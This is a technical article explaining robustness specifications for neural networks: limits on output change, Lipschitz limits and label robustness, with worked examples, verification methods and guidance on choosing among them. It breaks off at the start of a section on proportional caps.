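# Relational Robustness Specifications for Neural Networks

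## What a limit on output change requires

A relational robustness specification compares two runs of the same neural network and requires that whenever the two inputs are close together, the outputs are too. Engineers want this guarantee when a network's output controls something that should not change abruptly. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that runs a car's adaptive cruise control, whose commands should not change drastically between similar traffic situations.

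Training adjusts a network on a finite set of examples, and its behaviour on other inputs is unknown until somebody checks. Image classifiers can assign a completely different label to an image after a distortion too slight for a person to see. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats smoothness as a requirement for any network, whatever its task, because the requirement also covers inputs that nobody trained on or tested.

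### Networks, scores and distances

A neural network is a function f that takes a vector (a list of n numbers) and returns another vector of m numbers. The inputs may be pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and the outputs may be a steering angle or one score for each of several classes. The network computes in layers, and each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function called the activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output.

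Much of the verification literature concentrates on one activation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning its input space divides into regions and f follows a single linear formula within each. The standard test case is a set of 45 such networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers about the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and returns five scores, one for each possible advisory, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right".

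In a classifier the raw scores go by the name of logits, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label. Most classifiers then convert the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities with the softmax function:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₘ))

A limit on output change has to specify which quantity it bounds, because outputs with different logits can have identical probabilities. Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The word "confidence" is ambiguous, because Katz and colleagues use it for the raw value of an output unit, while *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the highest softmax probability.

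"Close" also needs a definition. The distance between two vectors can be measured by taking a norm of their difference. The ∞-norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates of the difference. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. Two inputs that differ by 0.3 in one coordinate and 0.4 in another are 0.4 apart in the ∞-norm and 0.5 apart in the 2-norm. The gap can be much larger when there are many coordinates. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image changes by 0.1, the ∞-norm of the change is 0.1 and the 2-norm is 2.8.

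The seminal 2013 work on adversarial inputs, restated in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), looked for the smallest change to an input, measured by the 2-norm, that would produce a wrong output. People who verify networks mostly prefer the ∞-norm, partly because a bound on it splits into separate upper and lower bounds on each coordinate's difference, and solvers handle such linear conditions well.

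### The limit and a small example

Write D for the set of inputs that the requirement covers. The output-change limit (ε, δ) is then:

for all x, x' in D: if ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ δ

The input tolerance ε is the largest distance between two inputs that the requirement compares, and the output tolerance δ is the largest difference it allows between their outputs. A larger ε or a smaller δ makes the requirement stricter. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives a more general pattern in which close inputs must have "similar" outputs, and whoever writes the specification decides what "similar" means. A limit on output change defines two outputs as similar if the distance between them, measured in a chosen norm, is at most δ.

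A network can meet a limit on output change without producing correct outputs. A network that returns 7 for every input meets every such limit, so the requirement only makes sense alongside separate evidence that the network performs its task.

A network with one input, two ReLUs and one output is enough to see the limit at work:

f(x) = ReLU(4x) − ReLU(4x − 1)

When x is below 0, both ReLUs return 0, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 0.25, only the first is active, so f(x) = 4x. Above 0.25, both are active, so f(x) = 4x − (4x − 1) = 1.

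Let ε = 0.1. Since f has one input and one output, both norms reduce to the absolute value of the difference. The slope of f is never more than 4, so two inputs at most 0.1 apart have outputs at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 apart. Any two inputs on the ramp that are exactly 0.1 apart have outputs exactly 0.4 apart, as the first row below shows.

| x | x' | f(x) | f(x') | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
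| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With ε = 0.1, the network thus meets the limit for δ = 0.4 but not for δ = 0.3. Someone who had tried only the last three pairs would have measured a largest change of 0.2, half the true figure, and might have taken that as a safe value for δ. The largest change is 4ε until ε reaches 0.25, and then it stays at 1 because the output is always between 0 and 1. For the same reason, a limit with δ = 1 holds for this network whatever ε is, so an engineer learns nothing new from it.

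### Why a violation takes two inputs

Suppose the requirement is ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, and a tester runs the small network on x = 0.2 and gets 0.8. This result alone can't show a violation, because a network that returned 0.8 for every input would give the same result and meet any limit on output change. The same reasoning applies to the output of 0.4 at x = 0.1. The tester can find the violation only by comparing the two results. The inputs differ by 0.1, but the outputs differ by 0.4, which is more than δ.

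Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, contrast a limit on output change with label robustness, the older requirement that the predicted class stay the same for all inputs near one given input. In label robustness, the given input's class is known in advance, so a single run on a nearby input can expose a failure. When both inputs may vary, "Only in pair, these inputs form a counterexample." A counterexample to the limit on output change is two inputs within ε of each other whose outputs differ by more than δ.

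Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty, a term from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property, such as "the output never exceeds 1", can be checked on each run separately, and a system has the property if every run passes. A hyperproperty applies to the whole set of runs together. One pair of runs that breaks a limit on output change is enough to refute it, whatever the other runs do. Requirements that can be refuted with two runs are called 2-safety properties. Some other hyperproperties are much harder to refute. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service whose response time, averaged over all possible executions, must stay under a second. However many slow responses an observer has recorded, enough quick ones elsewhere could still bring the average down.

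The converse does not hold, of course. A million good pairs do not prove the limit, because D normally contains infinitely many. This is the job of a verifier, a program that takes the network and the requirement and looks either for a proof that covers every input in D or for a counterexample. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, works by asking the opposite question. For the small network it would search for numbers x and x' that satisfy

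|x − x'| ≤ 0.1 and |f(x) − f(x')| > 0.3

If no such numbers exist, the limit holds. If the search finds some, they are the counterexample pair. A verifier is sound if it never approves a false requirement and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Many faster verifiers are incomplete. They calculate with ranges somewhat wider than the network's real ones, so they sometimes report a pair that does not break the limit. Fukuda and colleagues point out that one can check a suspicious pair by running the network on both inputs.

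Because the second input is also free, the search has to cover two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so two copies of the small network, with four ReLUs, have at most 16 combinations of states to consider. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs and, in the worst case, 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. Good algorithms skip nearly all of these, but the problem is NP-complete even for a single copy, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

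### Where the idea comes from

Conditions on pairs of inputs are much older than neural networks. Lipschitz continuity, named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), requires that the distance between two outputs of a function never exceed a constant L times the distance between the inputs. Uniform continuity is a weaker condition, which requires that for every output tolerance, however small, some input tolerance works across the whole domain. Every ReLU network satisfies both, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces joined without gaps. Even a network with a slope of one million is Lipschitz continuous, so neither condition is much use to an engineer until someone specifies values for the constant or the tolerances.

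Analysis textbooks write δ for the input tolerance and ε for the output tolerance. Both 2017 papers by Katz and colleagues follow this convention, as do Boetius and Leue. Fukuda and colleagues instead use ε for the input and δ for the output, as in the formula above. It is worth checking which convention each paper uses before copying numbers from one to another.

The technique of checking pairs of runs comes from computer security. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) shows how to prove that a program does not leak secrets, meaning that its public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. This too is a statement about two runs, since any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs, even if their secrets differ. The method, called self-composition, joins the program to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed,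 so that one run of the longer program contains two runs of the original. The requirement then becomes an ordinary property of a single run, which existing proof tools can handle: if the public variables match their copies at the start, they match at the end. This requirement is in one way stricter than an output-change limit, since it lets the secrets differ by any amount but allows no change in the public output.

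Clarkson and Schneider credit Terauchi and Aiken with extending the method to every property "that can be refuted by observing two finite traces", where a trace is the record of one run. Clarkson and Schneider then proved that if k runs are always enough to refute a requirement, a system meets it exactly when k copies of the system, run in parallel, meet a corresponding ordinary safety property. The case k = 2 is the theory behind the two copies in the verifier's search. Athavale and colleagues show that the construction is especially simple for a neural network. Duplicating every unit and connection gives one larger network that takes x and x' together and returns f(x) and f(x').

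The output-change limit appeared in work on neural networks in 2017. Near the end of the evaluation in *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues describe a variant called global adversarial robustness, which uses two side-by-side copies of the network, an ∞-norm bound on the distance between their inputs, and a cap on the change in each output. They could prove it only for small networks. Their second paper that year defines the property formally and gives the reasons for wanting it. Proving label robustness at one input does not establish it at inputs nobody checked, and each input needs its own tolerance, because an input near the boundary between two classes can be disturbed less before its label changes than one far from it. A requirement that scores stay similar across a whole region, rather than that labels stay the same, can use one ε and one δ throughout, including at the boundary.

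The tools of the time could not do this. Reluplex could handle several hundred units when one input was fixed, but only a few dozen when both varied. Katz and colleagues therefore suggested a temporary compromise, which fixed one input and set a cap, δ, on the change in every score. They tried it on an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs, with an input tolerance of 0.018. At three of them, no score changed by as much as 0.01. The fourth failed at 0.01 and passed at 0.02. The fifth failed at both and passed only at 0.03, in a proof that took more than ten hours without parallel machines. At the last two inputs, whether the network counted as robust therefore depended on a difference of 0.01 in δ, even with the same input tolerance, and the mathematics does not determine which value an aircraft needs.

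Tools have since improved. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks with up to 500 ReLUs, while the previous best method for the same task handled at most 15. However, its requirement concerns labels that the network assigns with high confidence rather than the size of the output change, though both requirements are called global robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists further meanings and finds no agreed definition. A claim that a network is "globally robust" is therefore hard to use unless it includes the formula, with the norm, the domain and both tolerances.

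## Deciding whether to constrain the label or the output

A robustness requirement for a classifier can apply to the predicted label or to the scores and probabilities used to choose it, and a network can easily pass one and fail the other. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions that researchers were using, often without stating them, in methods for training robust networks. Each definition fixes one input x̂, usually a training example, and sets a condition on the output at every x within ε of x̂.

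| Requirement | Name in Casadio and colleagues | Condition on f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Label robustness | Classification robustness | The class with the highest output is y |
| Strong classification robustness | The same | f_y(x) ≥ η |
| Output-change limit | Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz limit | Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x̂‖ |

Here y is the correct class of x̂, f_y(x) is the output for that class, and η is a threshold between 0 and 1.

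Strong classification robustness constrains the probability of the correct class rather than the label because of how training works. Training reduces a penalty by changing the weights in small steps, so the penalty has to respond to small changes in the weights. A penalty based on the label does not, because the label stays the same until it suddenly switches. DL2, a system that turns logical conditions into training penalties, therefore replaces the condition on the label with a requirement that the correct class have a probability of at least 0.52.

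### Which requirement implies which

A Lipschitz limit L implies an output-change limit with δ = Lε, because inputs at most ε apart then have outputs at most Lε apart.

Meeting an output-change limit doesn't guarantee meeting a given Lipschitz limit, because the output can change by the full δ between two inputs however close they are. For example, the output of the network f(x) = ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1), with k > 0, climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/k. Every such network meets the output-change limit with δ = 1 for any ε, but its steepest slope is k, so no single L covers them all. Casadio and colleagues state that some models meet an output-change limit but no Lipschitz limit at all. This is true of functions that jump, but every ReLU network meets some Lipschitz limit, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the same holds for any other feed-forward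 network made of standard layers. (Attention layers, which are typical of language models, are an exception.) The practical problem is that ε and δ don't determine how large L has to be.

Strong classification robustness implies label robustness when η is above 0.5, because probabilities add up to 1 and a class with more than half must be the highest. This doesn't hold for lower thresholds. For example, if η is 0.4 and the network gives the correct class 0.40, a second class 0.45 and a third 0.15, it meets the threshold but predicts the wrong label. Label robustness does not imply strong classification robustness at any η above 0.5 when there are three or more classes, because the correct class can have the highest probability at 0.40, with the others at 0.35 and 0.25.

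The argument also requires the outputs to be probabilities. A raw score of 0.6 for the correct class exceeds a threshold of 0.52 even if another class has a score of 5. This requirement is easy to overlook because many verifiers cannot handle softmax, so people remove it before checking the network. Casadio and colleagues removed it and clamped the scores to between −100 and 100 instead.

### Why neither family implies the other

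To compare the label requirements with the limits on output change, Casadio and colleagues imagine two images of a handwritten 7. The network gives one an 85% chance of being a 7 and the other 51%. A small disturbance then changes the probability, and the label becomes 9 whenever 7 is no longer the most likely digit. The table applies a limit of δ = 0.1 to the change in the probability of a 7.

| Before | After | New label | Label robustness | Output-change limit, δ = 0.1 |
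|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 7 | Met | Met |
| 85% | 45% | 9 | Broken | Broken |
| 51% | 49% | 9 | Broken | Met |
| 51% | 91% | 7 | Met | Broken |

The fall from 51% to 49% changes the label, although the network was almost undecided both before and after. The label stays the same in the rise from 51% to 91%, although a trivial disturbance has made an almost undecided network nearly certain. Each case meets one requirement and breaks the other, so neither requirement implies the other. Casadio and colleagues argue that label robustness gives the wrong result in both cases, and that the same analysis holds for any pairing of a label requirement with a limit on change.

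When the network is confident about an image, a small change in its output cannot flip the label, but a large change may not flip it either. A fall from 85% to 55%, for example, leaves the label at 7 but is three times the limit. Their further conclusion, that the two families agree about such images, is therefore only half right.

A real network's confidence can change greatly while its label stays the same. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) searched for small image changes that alter a classifier's confidence without changing any label. Average confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.465 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 0.980 to 0.591 for one trained on German traffic signs. Accuracy did not change, so monitoring only the labels would not have revealed the attacks.

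Training a network to keep its labels stable only partly protects its confidence scores. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) measured the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Label-preserving changes with ε = 2/255 raised the gap from 3.7 to 47.2 percentage points in an ordinary network for photographs. In a network trained on deliberately disturbed images, the gap rose from 9.0 to at most 13.5 points.

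The two families are incomparable as requirements on the same network, but *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows how to rewrite an output-change limit as label robustness of a larger network. The larger network computes f(x̂) and f(x) and returns every difference between them with both signs, plus an extra output that always equals δ. This extra output is the highest exactly when no difference exceeds δ. For the small network with x̂ = 0.1, f(x̂) = 0.4 and δ = 0.3, the new outputs are f(x) − 0.4, 0.4 − f(x) and 0.3. At x = 0.2 they are 0.4, −0.4 and 0.3, so the extra output is no longer the highest and the limit is violated. A program that can only check labels can therefore also check an output-change limit. Wurm also proves that for ReLU networks and the ∞-norm the two problems are equally hard in the worst case, so worst-case difficulty is no reason to prefer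 one of them.

### Data near a class boundary

Casadio and colleagues' main objection to label requirements is that imposing them at every training example means assuming that all the examples lie more than ε from any class boundary. A label should stay the same throughout the region around x̂ only if no boundary runs through that region. If some examples lie within ε of a boundary, the specification can contradict itself. Suppose one training image has the label 7, another has the label 9, and they are 0.15 apart. With ε = 0.1, the image halfway between them is 0.075 from each, so it would have to be both a 7 and a 9. No network can satisfy that, and the same contradiction arises whenever two examples of different classes are at most 2ε apart.

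Casadio and colleagues concede that the assumption is usually valid, because most datasets give each example a single label rather than a set of probabilities. They also concede that label robustness is the easiest of the four to understand. It has one parameter, ε, and the others have two. L is the hardest parameter to interpret because it relates a distance between inputs to a distance between outputs. If L is 2, for example, the probabilities can change by at most twice the pixel distance between two images, and few people could say what that means in practice.

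A label records which class an annotator chose for an image, not how far the image lies from the nearest class boundary. If ε is large enough, the images within ε of the original can include some that people would put in a different class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows this with handwritten digits. The researchers took a network that had been proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Staying within that range, they altered images until people saw a different digit. The network's label matched the one people gave for 60% of the images altered by a program, but for only 12% of those altered by hand, which is about what guessing would achieve. The proof was sound, but the requirement had forced the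 network to keep its label under changes that turn one digit into another.

A much smaller ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at the customary ε of 8/255. It estimated, from a small study with human judges, that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

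An output-change limit never contradicts itself in this way, since a constant network always satisfies it, but if ε is too large, accurate networks will fail it. In the example of the 7 and the 9 that are 0.15 apart, both outputs must be within δ of the output for the image halfway between them, so they can differ by at most 2δ. With δ = 0.1, a network that gives the 7 a 95% chance of being a 7 must give the 9 at least a 75% chance of being a 7. Before choosing either kind of requirement, it makes sense to compute the smallest distance between training examples of different classes and compare it with 2ε.

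### When a bounded change guarantees the label

A limit on the change in the logits does protect the label wherever the network's decision is clear enough. The relevant quantity is the score gap, the highest logit minus the second highest. Suppose that no logit moves by more than δ. In the worst case the highest logit falls by δ and its closest rival rises by δ, which shrinks the gap by 2δ. The label is therefore safe if

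score gap > 2δ

Suppose two logits are 3.0 and 2.2, a gap of 0.8, and each can change by at most δ. With δ = 0.3, the worst case is 2.7 against 2.5, and the label stays the same. With δ = 0.5, the worst case is 2.5 against 2.7, and the label flips. The worst case is a tie at 2.6 when δ is 0.4, half the gap. When the gap is below 2δ, the label can change but does not have to. With δ = 0.5, for example, both logits could rise by 0.5, to 3.5 and 2.7, and the gap would still be 0.8.

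The condition is less strict if the limit applies to the 2-norm of the change. Let the highest logit fall by a and its rival rise by b. Under a Lipschitz limit L in the 2-norm, the whole vector of logits moves by at most Lε, so a² + b² ≤ (Lε)². The gap shrinks by a + b, and

(a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² ≤ 2(Lε)²

The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·Lε, and the label is safe if

score gap > √2·L·ε

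Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this condition in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and used it to calculate a safe input tolerance for each image. With a gap of 0.8 and L = 2, the label is safe for every ε below 0.8 / (2√2), or about 0.28. By the same reasoning, if the output change is limited to δ in the 2-norm, the label is safe when the gap exceeds √2·δ. Logits of 3.0 and 2.2 are therefore safe at δ = 0.5 after all, because their gap of 0.8 exceeds √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71. Brau and colleagues give the general rule, in which the factor multiplying δ is 2 for the ∞-norm, √2 for the 2-norm and 1 for the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

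Once δ or L is known, applying these conditions takes only one run of the network to read off the gap. How much they guarantee depends on how close the value used for L is to the true constant. Finding the exact constant of a large network is not feasible, so people calculate an upper bound. For a network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound was about 40 times the true constant, which makes the guaranteed ε about 40 times smaller than the true constant would give.

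The converse fails, because a stable label puts no bound on the scores. Consider a network with one input and two logits:

z₁ = 1 + ReLU(1000x) and z₂ = 0

The first logit is always higher, so the label never changes, whatever ε is. But the first logit rises from 1 at x = 0 to 101 at x = 0.1, so with ε = 0.1 the network fails every output-change limit δ below 100.

### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 10 keeps the highest logit highest at every input, so no label changes and the network is exactly as label-robust as before. But every change in a logit becomes ten times as large. If the logits used to move by as much as 0.3, they now move by as much as 3, and the network fails the limit with δ = 0.3 that it used to meet.

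Rescaling the logits can also make a network pass without making its labels more stable, which is worse for anyone who relies on the result. For example, a network whose logits move by 3 can pass at δ = 0.3 if its logits are divided by 10. Tsuzuku and colleagues raised this objection to training methods that only limit L, because an extra scaling layer can give a network any Lipschitz constant without affecting its predictions. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) makes the more general point that functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can reproduce practically any division of inputs into two classes, however intricate the boundary, because the limit only constrains how steeply the scores rise on either side of it.

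A value of δ or L for logits is therefore of little use for judging labels unless it is compared with the score gap, which scales with the logits. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the Lipschitz condition. Dividing the logits by T divides both the gap and L by T, so the safe tolerance, gap / (√2·L), stays the same.

Rescaling does matter to people who use the probabilities. With two classes, logits of 3.0 and 2.2 give the leading class a probability of 69%. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises it to 99.97%, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 52%. Engineers often rescale deliberately, using temperature scaling, in which they choose the scale factor so that the network's confidence matches how often it is right. For one network of Chiron and colleagues, the best factor was about 1.85. If that network had been verified with δ = 0.3 before rescaling, the result would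 afterwards hold only for δ = 0.56.

### Outputs without labels, and the correct answer as a reference

A network that returns a steering angle or an estimated speed has no classes to choose from. With a single output, the "highest output" is always the same one, so every network would satisfy the definition of label robustness. Dividing the range into bands, such as "left", "straight" and "right", creates labels but also adds boundaries that the task does not have. If "right" begins at 5 degrees, a change from 4.9 to 5.1 degrees breaks the requirement, but a change from 5.1 to 40 degrees does not.

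Regression, the prediction of continuous quantities, therefore needs a limit on how much the output can change. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses such a limit for a network that steers a drone, and checks it around each training point. This requirement is weaker than the Lipschitz limit the paper also defines, because any counterexample to it also violates the Lipschitz limit, but the reverse is not always true.

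In both families, the engineer also chooses whether to compare f(x) with the network's own output at x̂ or with the correct answer. Casadio and colleagues define label robustness using the correct class y. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the Vehicle specification language, does the same and treats this version as the simplest place to start. Suppose that a network classifies an image of a 7, and every image within ε of it, as a 9. Its label is stable, but it fails the requirement even at x̂, the original image. From the verdict alone, the engineer can't tell whether to look for instability or for an ordinary misclassification.

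The same confusion arises with numerical outputs if the condition is ‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ δ. If the correct value y is 1 and the network returns 0.6 throughout the region, it fails at δ = 0.3 even though its output never changes. Passing does guarantee some stability, since two outputs within δ of the same value are within 2δ of each other, but the condition is primarily a test of accuracy. In training, a penalty based on it pushes the network towards correct answers as well as stable ones, and the ordinary training penalty already pushes it towards correct answers. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with the network's current output, so that the weights on the two penalties keep their meaning. They note that this advice doesn't work for strong classification robustness, because finding the class the network currently predicts requires taking the highest output, which is the operation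 the definition was meant to avoid.

A network can satisfy a specification that leaves out the correct answer while being stable and wrong. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate of label robustness can apply to a confident mistake as well as to a correct answer. They therefore also measure accuracy, by counting the test inputs on which the network is both correct and stable. Reporting accuracy and robustness separately before combining them shows which one needs improvement.

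### Choosing for a particular use

Casadio and colleagues advise avoiding label requirements wherever possible because they can cause contradictions. That seems too sweeping. If a machine sorts parcels by the network's chosen class and ignores the scores, the network can violate a limit on the logits through changes that affect nobody. The choice between the two constraints should depend on how the network's output is used.

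| What depends on the output | Suitable requirement | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen class | Label robustness | Examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart |
| A rule that accepts a class only above a set probability | Strong classification robustness, with η at that level | η is above 0.5 and the outputs are probabilities |
| A price, a ranking or a person's judgement that uses the probability | Output-change limit on the probabilities | Somebody can say what change in probability would alter the decision |
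| A continuous command or estimate | Output-change limit | δ is in the units of the task |
| A system in which smaller disturbances must have smaller effects | Lipschitz limit | Somebody can explain L in terms of the task |

The Lipschitz limit is the most demanding of these, and none of the networks that Casadio and colleagues trained satisfied it in verification. Label robustness is also demanding if it must hold at every possible input, and Wurm notes that hardly any useful classifier meets that requirement.

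Some applications need to constrain both the label and the output. Emde and colleagues describe a lender whose network predicts whether a customer will default. The lender uses the label to decide on the loan and the probability to set its price, so it needs one guarantee that the label stays the same and another that the probability stays within bounds.

A limit on how much the probability can change is not enough by itself if the next step has a cut-off. Emde and colleagues mention medical systems that use confidence to decide whether a human expert should review a case. Suppose a hospital refers every case below 80% to a specialist, and the network meets an output-change limit of 5 percentage points. A meaningless disturbance can then lower a case from 83% to 78% and cause a referral. Only cases at 85% or above, or below 75%, are certain to stay on the same side of the cut-off. The required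 margin is δ rather than 2δ because the cut-off is fixed, whereas a rival class's probability can also change.

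## Choosing the form of the limit and the output distance

An engineer who has decided to bound the output change still has to choose how the bound should depend on the distance between the inputs. The limit (ε, δ) is a fixed cap, because it allows the same change δ whether two inputs almost coincide or lie the full ε apart. A Lipschitz limit allows less change the closer the inputs are, and a proportional cap allows more change where the output is larger. For all x and x' in D, the three forms are:

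fixed cap: if ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ δ

Lipschitz limit: ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ L·‖x − x'‖

proportional cap: if ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ ρ·‖f(x)‖

Here ρ is a fraction, such as 0.1 for a change of 10%.

| Form | Change allowed between nearly identical inputs | Change allowed between inputs more than ε apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | δ | Not stated directly |
| Lipschitz limit | Almost none | L times the distance, however large |
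| Proportional cap | ρ times the size of the output | Not stated directly |

Boetius and Leue write both the fixed cap and the Lipschitz limit as hyperproperties, but the two formulas use the inputs differently. Under a fixed cap, the distance between two inputs only determines whether the cap applies to that pair, and the verifier then compares the distance between the outputs with a constant. A Lipschitz limit applies to every pair, and the verifier uses the inputs to calculate how far apart the outputs may be.

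### Very small and very large distances

Because a fixed cap does not limit steepness, a network can meet ε = 0.1, δ = 0.3 even if its output climbs from 0 to 0.3 while x moves by one millionth. A Lipschitz limit of 3 also allows a change of 0.3 between inputs 0.1 apart, but only three millionths between inputs one millionth apart.

The steep climb can be harmful even though the engineer has already accepted changes of 0.3, because it can make them happen much more often. Suppose ε = 0.1 is a sensor's worst error, which is rare, and its everyday noise is a thousand times smaller. If the true reading sits on the steep climb, everyday noise can make the output flicker between 0 and 0.3 at every measurement. A brake may cope with one such change but not with twenty a second.

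Over large distances, the Lipschitz limit is the less accurate of the two because it applies the steepest slope to the whole distance. The small network f from the first section climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of 4 and is flat elsewhere, so the smallest constant that works is L = 4. At ε = 0.5, the limit is 4 × 0.5 = 2, but the output of f can change by at most 1.

Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026) give a more extreme case in *Beyond Lipschitz*. The function tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which allows a change of 200 between −100 and 100, although tanh always stays between −1 and 1. They also show that a Lipschitz limit can be too strict. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but it has no Lipschitz constant there because it is infinitely steep at 0. If a network with L = 1 is trained to approximate it, the network's output can change by at most 0.25 between x = 0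 and x = 0.25, while the square root changes by 0.5, so the network must be wrong by at least 0.125 at one or both of these points. A fixed cap of δ = 0.1 at ε = 0.01 avoids this conflict because the square root satisfies it.

Dölz and colleagues propose looking at every distance at once through the modulus of continuity:

ω(t) = the largest ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ over all x, x' in D at most t apart

A fixed cap constrains one point of this curve, ω(ε) ≤ δ. A Lipschitz limit requires the whole curve to stay on or below the line Lt. An engineer who cares about two scales can set two fixed caps, for instance δ = 0.04 at ε = 0.01 to limit flicker and δ = 1 at ε = 0.5 to limit large swings. The small network meets both, since its ω(t) is 4t up to t = 0.25 and 1 from there on.

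One can estimate the curve by taking the largest output difference among all pairs of data points at most t apart. On a set of Californian house prices, the curve of a well-fitted network followed that of the data at larger distances. An overfitted network's curve rose above the data's, and an underfitted network's output hardly varied at any distance. A finite sample can only underestimate ω(t), so the estimate helps in choosing the form of the limit but cannot show that a network meets the limit. Dölz and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most 3ω(r) if every point of D lies within r/2 of a sample and r is no larger than t. For the small network, samples 0.01 apart give r = 0.01 and a shortfall of at most 0.12, but no dataset covers a space of 784 pixels that densely.

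### Chaining short steps into long ones

A fixed cap limits the change between distant inputs if it is global (both inputs range over all of D) and D is convex (the straight line between any two points of D stays inside D).

Take two inputs x and x' at distance d, and let N be d/ε rounded up, written ⌈d/ε⌉. Divide the line between them into N equal steps. Each step has length d/N, which is at most ε, and every dividing point lies in D because D is convex. The limit therefore applies to each step, and the output changes by at most δ each time. By the triangle inequality, the total change is no larger than the sum of the N changes:

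‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ δ·⌈d/ε⌉

For the small network with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the chained bound compares with the Lipschitz limit as follows.

| Distance d | True largest change | Bound from L = 4 | Bound from chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Since rounding up adds less than 1, the chained bound is always below (δ/ε)·d + δ. Over long distances, a global fixed cap therefore works like a Lipschitz limit of δ/ε with an extra allowance of δ. The two forms differ mainly at distances below ε, where the fixed cap gives only the constant bound δ. No better general bound exists, because a network's output can rise like a staircase, in almost vertical steps of δ spaced slightly more than ε apart. Two inputs within ε of each other then have at most one whole step between them, while inputs 5ε apart can have five.

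Chaining also makes some caps redundant. A global cap of δ = 0.04 at ε = 0.01 already implies a cap of δ = 0.4 at ε = 0.1, so adding that cap separately has no effect. A second cap at a larger distance helps only if it is stricter than the chained bound. For example, a cap of δ = 1 at ε = 0.5 helps because the chained bound there is δ = 2.

If δ = 0, the bound is 0 at every distance, so label robustness can hold at every input of a convex domain only if the network gives all inputs the same label, as Boetius and Leue observe.

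The argument fails if D has gaps wider than ε. For example, if D consists of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, no chain of steps of 0.1 crosses the gap, and the outputs on the two sides can differ by any amount. The argument also fails for a requirement that fixes one input, because the limit then applies only to pairs that include that input, and the second step does not.

### Caps proportional to the output

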